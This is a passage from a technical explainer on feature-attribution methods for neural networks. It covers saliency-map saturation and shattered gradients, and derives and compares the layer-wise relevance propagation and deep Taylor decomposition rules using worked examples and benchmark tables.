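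Saturation also occurs in full-sized networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured it in Inception, an image network, by multiplying all the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet photographs by a factor between 0 and 1. In the deepest layer examined, which had 50,176 neurons, any factor above 0.6 produced nearly the same pattern of activations as the full image (a cosine distance below 0.01). Much of the network's response therefore occurs well before the image reaches full brightness, where a saliency map takes its gradient. Integrated Gradients addresses this by also using gradients at darker versions of the image.

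### Noise and shattered gradients

Saliency maps are also noisy. High scores often appear as scattered specks, with neighbouring pixels getting very different values. One possible cause is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. For ReLU(x − 10), the gradient is 0 at x = 9.99 and 1 at x = 10.01, though the output changes by only 0.01. A deep network has many such switching points.

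Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how these jumps add up with depth to understand why very deep networks are hard to train, not to produce explanations. In their simplest experiment, they took untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the weights of the active neurons. A small step in the input switches only a few neurons, so the gradient changes gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated and looked like white noise, an effect Balduzzi and colleagues call shattering.

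They also derived how fast the correlation falls with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network whose neurons are all active. In an untrained network the weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths that both inputs activate. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. In a network with L layers, each input therefore activates (1/2)^L of the paths, and both activate (1/4)^L. The correlation is the shared fraction divided by the fraction each input activates, which is (1/2)^L.

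The skip connections in residual networks slow this decline. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's ReLUs. In each layer, the bypass contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, while the ReLUs contribute 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.5/2, or 3/4.

It falls much more slowly still with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. The result then also depends on β, which scales each layer's contribution relative to the bypass.

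| Network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | (1/2)^L | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections, batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Skip connections, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly 10/√L | 0.7 |

The formulas in the last two rows are approximate, and 10/√L would give 1 at 100 layers. The 0.7 comes from the exact calculation.

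These formulas describe typical pairs of inputs, not pairs that are especially close. Two inputs that activate exactly the same neurons have the same gradient at any depth. The evidence about neighbouring inputs comes from the experiment with 256 points. Balduzzi and colleagues also looked at convolutional networks on small photographs and found that similarities between the gradients of different images disappeared quickly with depth in plain networks, but were still visible at 50 layers in residual networks.

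Shattering may explain noisy saliency maps, but only indirectly. It refers to how the gradient changes between inputs, whereas the specks in a saliency map are differences between pixels within a single gradient. If an invisible change to the photograph would rearrange the specks, we can learn little about the photograph from their exact positions. SmoothGrad applies this idea by averaging the maps of several slightly altered copies of the photograph.

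The analysis also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists shattering among the causes of unstable explanations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. The model does seem to matter, since *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs often have sharper and sparser gradients.

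### Use in 2025 and 2026

Plain saliency maps remain a common starting point. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches them first, notes that they tend to be noisy, and moves on to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and averages it over each map to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values of the sum. The resulting heatmap is coarser than a saliency map but usually easier to associate with an object.

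Medical researchers now use Grad-CAM far more than plain gradients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of them, LRP in five, and Integrated Gradients or conventional saliency maps in four. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies and found Grad-CAM in 31 and saliency maps in three.

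Guided backpropagation also remains in use despite its known faults. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network that detects a heart-rhythm disorder. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, still includes the deconvnet, which its *API Reference* lists as "Deconvolution" alongside "Saliency" and "Guided Backprop".

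## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide up a prediction?

LRP starts from the output's value and divides it among the inputs, whereas gradient methods start from the output's slope. Bach and colleagues developed LRP for classifiers whose output is positive if an object is present and negative if it is absent. An output of zero then means maximal uncertainty, and an explanation should show how the pixels moved the output away from zero.

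They objected that a gradient can't do this, because a function's slope at a point has no direct relation to its value there. If we added 10 to the output of the example network, the output at (3, 1) would rise from 2 to 12, but the gradient would still be (1, −3). *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with the classifier f = 2·x1 + 2·x2. Its output is 4 and its gradient is (2, 2) at both (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The gradient doesn't show that the positive output comes from x1 at the first point, where the contributions are (6, −2), and from x2 at the second, where they are (−2, 6).

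The gradient also does not always point to the nearest decision boundary, where the output is zero. Moving downhill from a positive output may end in a local minimum where the output is still positive. In the example network, the nearest point to (3, 1) with an output of zero is (2.8, 1.6), which does lie exactly downhill because both hidden neurons stay active on the way. In a deep network, the slope may change many times before the boundary.

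Bach and colleagues considered taking the gradient at the boundary instead, in what they call a Taylor-type decomposition. It multiplies each entry of that gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its value at the boundary point. For the example network and the point (2.8, 1.6), the scores are 0.2·1 = 0.2 for x1 and −0.6·(−3) = 1.8 for x2, which sum to the output of 2. LRP doesn't need a boundary point, and for images a good one is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original, so we learn little from the difference between them. A point on the straight line to an image of another class may not look like a natural image.

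### Conservation and messages

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, not by a single formula. The output neuron's relevance is the output itself, and the relevance in every other layer must add up to the same amount:

f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the inputs

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where as much current leaves each junction as enters it.

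To achieve conservation, each neuron sends relevance back to its inputs in "messages". Write R(i←j) for the message from neuron j to its input i. The messages must satisfy two equations:

sum of R(i←j) over all inputs i = R(j)

R(i) = sum of R(i←j) over all neurons j that receive i

The first equation requires a neuron to pass on all of its relevance. The second defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages it receives. The messages between two layers therefore add up to the total relevance of the upper layer, which sends them, and also to that of the lower layer, which receives them, so the two totals are equal.

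Contribution propagation, an earlier method by Landecker and colleagues, also works backwards through a network. It requires each share to lie between 0 and 1, so everything a neuron passes back has the same sign as the neuron's own contribution. LRP drops this restriction, so a neuron with positive relevance can send a negative message to an input that lowered its activation.

Conservation alone is too weak to guarantee a sensible explanation. The division by absolute values, which turned contributions of 6 and −2 into scores of 3 and 1, satisfies it. In general, if t_d is the term that feature d adds to a linear classifier's output, this rule is

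R(d) = f(x) · |t_d| / (|t_1| + |t_2| + … + |t_n|)

Every score has the same sign as f(x). We can also apply the rule to each layer of the example network, treating the bias as one more term. This gives 1.33 to x1, 0.44 to x2 and 0.22 to the bias, which sum to 2. The score for x2 is positive even though removing x2 raises the output from 2 to 5.

Bach and colleagues therefore also want positive scores to mean evidence for the class and negative scores to mean evidence against it. They also suggest that if two inputs both raise the total of a neuron with positive relevance, the one that raises it more should receive at least as much relevance. Many rules still meet these conditions, and *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) describes LRP as "a principle which permits multiple solutions". *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport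 on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) narrows the choice by deriving particular rules as the unique solutions of an optimization problem in which conservation is a constraint.

### The basic rule

The simplest rule in the 2015 paper divides a neuron's relevance in the same proportions as its inputs contributed to its total. Input i, with activation a_i, contributes z_ij = a_i·w_ij to neuron j, where w_ij is the weight between them. The neuron's total z_j is the sum of these contributions and the bias b_j. The message is

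R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R(j)

An input therefore receives a large share only if it is active and has a large weight. If its contribution has the opposite sign to the total, the message it receives has the opposite sign to R(j).

In the example network at (3, 1), the output neuron has a relevance of 2. h1 contributes 2·2 = 4 to the output neuron and h2 contributes −1·2 = −2, for a total of 2. The relevance of h1 is therefore (4/2)·2 = 4, and that of h2 is (−2/2)·2 = −2.

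The total of h1 is also 2, made up of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. The total of h2 is 2 as well, made up of 3 from x1, 1 from x2 and −2 from the bias. The messages are as follows:

| Sender | To x1 | To x2 | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, relevance 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| h2, relevance −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | −3 | 2 |

The scores (3, −3) equal the gradient (1, −3) multiplied by the input (3, 1), as the basic rule's scores always do in a plain ReLU network like this one.

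The bias receives 2, equal to the entire output, and the inputs' scores sum to 0. The bias's share is positive because it reduces h2, and h2 lowers the output. Sarpong and Commey derive completeness from conservation between layers, but the derivation fails here because some of the relevance never reaches an input. Bach and colleagues give the fraction that passes through neuron j as 1 − b_j/z_j, and they allow the rest to be redistributed over the inputs. If x1 and x2 split the bias's 2 equally, their scores become (4, −2), which sum to the output. But these scores include the effect of the bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

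The activation function affects only how much relevance a neuron receives, through its activation, and not how the neuron divides that relevance. The calculation therefore needs no derivatives and works even for units whose output jumps. Bach and colleagues do expect the function to rise steadily and equal zero at zero, as ReLU and the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh) do, so that contributions to the total remain a sensible measure of contributions to the activation.

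### The epsilon rule

The basic rule can produce very large messages when a neuron's positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 100 and −99. The contributions sum to 1, so the neuron sends messages of 100 and −99. As the sum approaches zero with the relevance fixed, the messages grow without limit.

The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding a constant ε when the total is positive and subtracting it when the total is negative:

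R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R(j) if z_j ≥ 0

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j − ε) · R(j) if z_j < 0

With ε = 1, the messages in the example above shrink to 50 and −49.5. They sum to 0.5, and the stabilizer absorbs the other 0.5. The 2026 paper *Playing the network backward* therefore defines LRP as conserving relevance except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb.

The epsilon rule multiplies every message that neuron j would send under the basic rule by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a total of 10 passes on 95 per cent of its relevance, and one with a total of 0.1 passes on only 17 per cent. The rule therefore mainly suppresses neurons with weak or contradictory inputs. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the input.

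In the example network all three totals are 2, so setting ε = 0.5 at both layers multiplies the relevance by 2/2.5 = 0.8 at each layer. The scores shrink from (3, −3) to (1.92, −1.92), and the bias's share shrinks from 2 to 1.28. The stabilizers absorb the remaining 0.72.

### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule avoids near-cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of most later papers, it is

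R(i←j) = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R(j), with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution of input i to neuron j if that contribution is positive, and zero otherwise. z_j⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron j, including the bias if it is positive. z_ij⁻ and z_j⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. If a neuron has contributions of both signs, it sends out α·R(j) − β·R(j) = R(j), so the rule conserves relevance apart from what goes to the bias.

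With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 sends messages of 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it sends 1 and 0, because setting β to 0 removes the negative contributions.

Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1. Later papers, such as those by Montavon and colleagues and Samek and colleagues, use a minus sign and require α − β = 1, so the original setting α = 2, β = −1 becomes α = 2, β = 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) still uses the original convention, while *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses the later one. Putting β = 1 from the later convention into the original formula would make α = 0, so only inputs that lowered a neuron's total would receive any of its relevance.

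Published versions also differ in how they treat biases. The 2015 paper includes them in the denominators, but Montavon and colleagues leave them out of their formula. This matters for h2 in the example network, whose only negative contribution comes from its bias. Without the bias, the negative part of the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A small stabilizer makes the division possible, but the neuron then passes on twice its relevance when α = 2.

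### The procedure step by step

With any of these rules, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and store all the activations.
2. Choose a class, set the relevance of its output neuron to its logit, and set the relevance of the other output neurons to zero.
3. For each neuron in the current layer, use the chosen rule to calculate the messages to its inputs.
4. Add up the messages that each neuron in the layer below receives. The sum is that neuron's relevance.
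5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance reaches the input features.

Relevance propagation can start from a class other than the one the network predicted. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest doing this to look for evidence for that class, for example when the prediction is wrong. For a colour image, adding the relevance scores of a pixel's three colour channels gives the pixel's total contribution.

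LRP is a modified form of backpropagation that takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Montavon and colleagues show that software can process a whole layer in four operations. It calculates the neurons' totals, divides each neuron's relevance by its total, sends the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies the results by the activations of the layer below. Existing functions for running and training networks can perform most of these operations.

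Some layers, such as max-pooling layers, need their own rules. The original method gives all the relevance in each pooling region to the largest value, as backpropagation does with the gradient.

### The same prediction under four rules

The rules give these results for the example network at (3, 1), with α and β in the later convention:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
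| Basic | 3 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 1.92 | −1.92 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 5 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

Every row sums to the output of 2, but a heatmap shows only the columns for x1 and x2. Under the basic rule, a reader would see two scores that cancel out and no sign of the bias. The epsilon rule shrinks both scores by the same factor, so a heatmap scaled to its largest score would look the same under both rules. The heatmaps would differ in a network whose neurons have different totals.

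With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores sum to the output without counting the bias, but they also hide more than the other results in the table. The rule passes all of the output neuron's relevance to h1 and none to h2, then passes all of h1's relevance to x1. The zero for x2 wrongly suggests that x2 has no effect, when removing it would more than double the output.

With α = 2 and β = 1, x2 gets a nonzero score again, but the scores are much larger than the output they divide up. Each neuron with contributions of both signs sends out positive and negative messages whose sizes add up to three times its relevance. After two layers, the messages have a combined size of 18, although they still sum to 2. Some cancel at x1, which gets 8 from h1 and −3 from h2. The final scores of 5 and −5 are much larger in size than the removal scores of 2 and −3, so they can't be read as the effect of removing each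 input.

### Shapes and photographs

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on two kinds of image classifier, mostly by looking at the heatmaps. One was a bag-of-words model, which was still common in 2015. It describes an image by how strongly its small patches match each entry in a vocabulary of visual patterns, then passes the description to an SVM. LRP can work backwards through these stages too, dividing the score among the vocabulary entries, then among the patches that matched each entry, and then spreading each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

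The first test used artificial images with a known rule. The researchers trained a classifier to detect whether an image of 102 × 102 pixels contained at least one polygon, as opposed to only circles or nothing. They then made a heatmap of a larger picture with several shapes by averaging the results for overlapping tiles. Pixels near polygons had positive scores, pixels near circles had weakly negative ones, and empty areas were close to zero. The classifier had never received the shapes' positions. The heatmap could not show fine detail because a patch could be as large as 36 × 36 pixels, and pixels just outside a shape took on the shape's heatmap colour.

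This result relied on both LRP and a Taylor-type decomposition. The first step used the Taylor-type decomposition because the SVM's formula could not be split exactly into one part per vocabulary entry. The experiment on photographs of everyday scenes from the 2009 Pascal VOC challenge used an SVM that allowed an exact split.

The results for photographs were less expected. For "person", faces and hands scored highly, but hair alone did not. For "aeroplane", blue sky appeared to count as evidence, and the tail consistently counted against the class. For "cat", wood and plaster with a fur-like texture received positive scores. Other researchers had already suspected that classifiers used the sky to recognize aeroplanes, which makes that finding more believable. The negative scores for tails have no similar support, and nobody tested whether removing a tail would raise the classifier's score.

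### Handwritten digits and pixel flipping

The tests on neural networks began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the main experiments, the networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons and learned from digits shifted by up to four pixels in each direction. Bach and colleagues coded black pixels as 1 and white pixels as −1. The basic rule multiplies by the pixel's value, so blank areas could not have received any relevance if white had been 0.

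Blank areas were important in the heatmaps. The gap at the top of a 4 counted as evidence for "4" and against "9", since closing it would make a 9. The missing strokes on the left of a 3 counted against "8". The heatmaps were similar for networks with ReLU and with tanh. Positive and negative areas were more spread out for a network trained for 10,000 steps, with about 97 per cent accuracy, than for one trained for a million steps, with 99.2 per cent accuracy.

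The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on how the heatmaps looked. In pixel flipping, they changed the sign of pixels in an order set by their scores and measured how the network's prediction changed. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the score for the correct digit fall quickly, while flipping pixels with scores near zero had much less effect. These results held on average over all ten digits. They also held for blank pixels, and flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

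A similar test of negative scores had mixed results. The researchers made heatmaps of 3s for the class "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most against that class. At some stages, the network identified the digits as 8s. When they tried to turn 4s into 9s, the images became a noisy blob on top of a line, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

Pixel flipping shows that the scores contain information about the network. It is weaker evidence that LRP is better than a gradient, because the experiment compared high-scoring pixels with neutral and random ones, not with pixels chosen by another method. Bach and colleagues also acknowledge that digits favour their approach slightly. Almost every pixel in a digit image is black or white, so flipping one is a natural way to remove its information. Photographs have no equivalent operation, since a grey patch might hide a flower but not a grey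 road.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used an existing 15-layer network without retraining it. The heatmaps often highlighted what a person would look for, such as a rooster's comb or the red spots on a black widow spider, but some did not. For a tabby cat, part of the road under the animal scored highly, perhaps because its colour and texture resembled fur. The heatmaps for two photographs of toilet paper were uninformative, and the network's scores for that class were also low.

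In a photograph of a table lamp in front of boldly patterned wallpaper, LRP gave the wallpaper low scores despite its many strong edges. So LRP wasn't simply marking strong edges wherever they appeared in that image, which had been one worry, but this doesn't show that the scores within the lamp are right.

The researchers also compared three settings on the same photographs. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance. With ε = 100, the heatmaps were coarser and had fewer negative areas. They think this is because neurons whose contributions nearly cancel produce many of the negative messages, and a large ε suppresses these neurons most. They checked this on only a few images. The alpha-beta rule, with α = 2 and β = 1 in the later convention, gave mostly positive heatmaps. They expected this because the rule fixes the ratio of negative to positive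 messages at 1 to 2 for each neuron.

All three settings explain the same predictions of the same network, and we can't tell which is most faithful by looking at the heatmaps. Bach and colleagues say it is unclear how to judge a heatmap beyond visual inspection, and they offer pixel flipping only as a starting point. They also leave open whether dividing relevance in proportion to activation times weight has any mathematical justification.

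## Where do the propagation rules come from, and how are they chosen?

The paper that introduced LRP left open whether its rules had a mathematical justification. Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed one in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017). They describe the earlier choice of rules as mainly heuristic, with α and ε typically set to whatever values gave good heatmaps. They instead derive each rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and gradient at a nearby point.

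### One expansion per neuron

The starting point is the Taylor-type decomposition that Bach and colleagues had considered for a whole network. For each feature, it multiplies the gradient at a root point x̃, where the output is zero, by the difference x − x̃. Ideally, the root point lacks the evidence for the class but is otherwise close to the input x. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building and a copy in which only the building is blurred.

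Finding such a point for a whole deep network takes a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by making a separate expansion for each neuron. In the simplest case, a neuron's relevance equals its activation:

R(j) = ReLU(sum of a_i·w_ij + b_j)

While the neuron is active, its gradient with respect to input i is the weight w_ij, so input i receives w_ij·(a_i − ã_i), where ã is the root. To find a root, start at the actual inputs and move along a line with direction v until the neuron's total reaches zero. Solving for that point and substituting it into the expansion gives

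R(i←j) = v_i·w_ij / (sum of v_k·w_kj over all inputs k) · R(j)

The shares add up to R(j), and the bias receives nothing. Each choice of v gives a different propagation rule.

### The z-plus rule

The inputs to a hidden layer usually come from ReLUs, which never output negative values, so a sensible root shouldn't contain negative values either. Montavon and colleagues therefore reduce only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same proportion, and leave the others unchanged. In the formula, v_i = a_i if w_ij is positive, and v_i = 0 otherwise.

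This path always reaches a root if the bias is zero or negative, as the theory requires. If all the inputs with positive weights fell to zero, only negative contributions and the bias would remain, so the neuron would be off. Its total must therefore reach zero somewhere along the way. Substituting v into the formula gives the z-plus rule:

R(i←j) = a_i·w_ij⁺ / (sum of a_k·w_kj⁺ over all inputs k) · R(j)

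where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For non-negative inputs, this is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

In the example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has a relevance of 2 at (3, 1). Only x1 has a positive weight, so only x1 changes, falling from 3 to 1, where h1 reaches zero. The root is therefore (1, 1). The expansion gives 1·(3 − 1) = 2 to x1 and −1·(1 − 1) = 0 to x2, which has the same value at the root as at the input.

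### Rules for other kinds of input

If the inputs can take any real value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights, so v_i = w_ij. The resulting w-squared rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

R(i←j) = w_ij² / (sum of w_kj² over all inputs k) · R(j)

Pixels have a lowest value l and a highest value h. For these, Montavon and colleagues move inputs with positive weights towards l and inputs with negative weights towards h, which lowers the neuron's total without leaving the permitted range. This gives the z-B rule, where B stands for the box of permitted values:

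R(i←j) = q_ij / (sum of q_kj over all inputs k) · R(j), with q_ij = x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻

where w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The basic LRP rule also fits the scheme if the bias is left out of its denominator. Its path runs straight towards the origin, so v_i = x_i. The table compares the four rules for h1 at (3, 1), with pixel limits of 0 and 3 for the z-B rule.

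| Rule | Permitted inputs | Root | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Any range containing zero | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| z-plus | Zero or above | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| w-squared | Any real number | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| z-B | Between 0 and 3 | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The sign of x2's score depends on the root. Increasing x2 lowers h1. Under the basic rule, x2 is 0 at the root, so its actual value of 1 is an increase and counts as evidence against. Under the w-squared rule, x2 is 2 at the root, so the same value is a decrease and counts as evidence in favour.

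Every point (r, r) is a root of h1 and gives scores of 3 − r and r − 1. These sum to 2 for any r, so choosing the root amounts to choosing the scores. Requiring both scores to be non-negative still allows any r from 1 to 3.

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it conserves relevance and contains no negative scores. They prove that the z-plus, w-squared and z-B rules produce consistent heatmaps in networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. Like conservation alone, consistency does not guarantee that a heatmap is meaningful, because a heatmap that assigned all the relevance to the first pixel would also be consistent.

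### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues approximate this relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive factor that they treat as constant. The factor cancels out of the shares, so the same rules apply. With this approximation, every layer except the first must use the z-plus rule, and the first can use the w-squared or z-B rule.

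The factor between a neuron's relevance and its activation isn't really constant. Under the z-plus rule, h1 in the example network receives the whole output. Its relevance and activation are both 2 at (3, 1), a factor of 1, but they are 5 and 3 at (3, 0), a factor of about 1.67. On a digit task, Montavon and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the relevance from the activations, and its heatmaps were of similar quality.

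Deep Taylor decomposition was attractive in practice because it had no parameters to tune. Its heatmaps looked similar for two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet, whereas the original LRP rules needed different settings for each. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet. The original rules' heatmaps were sharper, however, and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain why.

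The theory of deep Taylor decomposition never covered all of LRP. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues wrote that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition only "in some cases".

### Where the roots may lie

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory violates its own assumptions. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same neurons stay active. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root and the input lie in the same region, but the gradient may be quite different in another region.

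The regions where a deep network is linear can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not avoid this problem. Although a single neuron has only one boundary, the relevance being expanded depends on the layers above, so the root must also stay in the region where those layers are linear.

The rules do not enforce this. In the example network, the region around (3, 1) is where x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 2. The basic rule's root for h1, (0, 0), lies outside this region because h2 is off there. The z-plus root, (1, 1), lies at the region's corner.

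Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules on a random network with three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases. For 1,000 inputs, they checked whether the network's gradient was the same at the roots as at the input, which must be true if they share a region. No rule passed every time. The gamma rule, a later compromise between the basic and z-plus rules, passed in 38.7 per cent of cases with γ = 1. These failures disprove any guarantee that the roots lie in the input's region, but because the network was untrained, they don't show how often the rules fail in practice.

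Keeping the roots inside the region creates a different problem. Suppose each layer uses the same root for all inputs in a region, which the theory allows. Sixt and Landgraf prove that, if no relevance is left over at the root, the scores reduce to

gradient of f · (x − x̃), feature by feature

For the example network with x̃ = (2.8, 1.6), where the output is zero, this gives scores of 0.2 and 1.8, the same as a single expansion of the whole network. In this case, the layer-by-layer calculation adds nothing to the ordinary gradient, and the method was developed partly because that gradient is noisy.

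The alternative is to let the root change with the input, as the z-plus rule does. Passing relevance down another layer requires differentiating the relevance function, and the derivative then includes the rate at which the root changes. The theory does not limit that rate, so choosing how the root changes can produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient". Smooth activation functions would remove the region boundaries, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative to the calculation.

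The critique shows that deriving a rule from deep Taylor decomposition is weak evidence in its favour, because the same method could produce other rules with very different results. This does not make the z-plus rule itself arbitrary, since once fixed, it gives one set of scores for each prediction. The theory still ensures that the shares add up, and it makes each rule's reference point explicit. It can also rule out roots outside the permitted inputs, but many roots usually remain.

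*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* gives a newer derivation with a similar gap. It derives the rule from an optimization problem, but someone must first choose a reference that weights the positive and negative contributions, and that choice determines the rule.

LRP's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Sixt and Landgraf. In their earlier chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues had already acknowledged that explanation has no commonly accepted mathematical definition. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a project page from Fraunhofer HHI, where several of the developers have worked, cites the Taylor justification alongside tests that alter pixels or use tasks with known answers. Other researchers still rely on that justification. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via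 Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents it as the common way to derive LRP rules.

### The gamma rule and composites

Meanwhile, practitioners had moved away from using z-plus almost everywhere. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method, discuss how to choose a rule for each layer "to deliver high explanation quality". One of the options is the gamma rule, which *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives, apart from a small stabilizer, as

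R(i←j) = a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / (sum of a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) over all inputs k) · R(j)

The rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. For h1 at (3, 1) with γ = 1, the contributions of 3 and −1 become 6 and −1, so the scores are 2·6/5 = 2.4 and 2·(−1)/5 = −0.4. The score of x2 is still negative, but closer to zero than under the basic rule. The corresponding root is (0.6, 0.6), which is outside the network's linear region.

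A composite uses different rules at different depths. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study of networks that rely on artefacts in their data, used the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the z-B rule near the input. The rules are chosen mostly for practical reasons. The basic rule gives noisy heatmaps when applied throughout a deep network, so *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) recommends it for the upper layers. The alpha-beta rule gives cleaner heatmaps but often marks the same areas whichever class is being explained. It also assumes positive activations, but a logit can be negative.

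### What Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured

Until 2019, researchers justified composites by how their heatmaps looked. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues measured how much of the relevance fell on the object. Their composite used the epsilon or basic rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. At the input, some versions added a flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

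They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and VGG-16, a deeper network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both datasets have boxes drawn around the objects. The inside ratio μ is the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the box. Since a large box collects more relevance by chance, they also calculated a weighted version:

μ_w = μ · (image area / box area)

If half of the relevance falls in a box covering a quarter of the image, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. Spreading relevance evenly over the image always gives a μ_w of 1. The table shows averages, with α and β in the later convention.

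| Method | VOC, μ_w | VOC, μ | ImageNet, μ_w | ImageNet, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, β = 1, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
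| α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

Composites clearly did best on VOC, where many photographs contain several kinds of object. Their advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the composite with α = 1 had a lower μ and almost the same μ_w as the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor ImageNet result to VGG-16's greater depth, which makes its gradients more shattered.

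The measure assumes that the networks base their decisions mainly on the object. To test this, the researchers replaced either the pixels inside the object's box or all the pixels outside it with average values from the training set. Covering the object lowered the class score more sharply than covering the background, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, though a network may still use the background in a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation's μ of 0.710 on ImageNet also calls for caution, because that method can largely reproduce the image regardless of the class.

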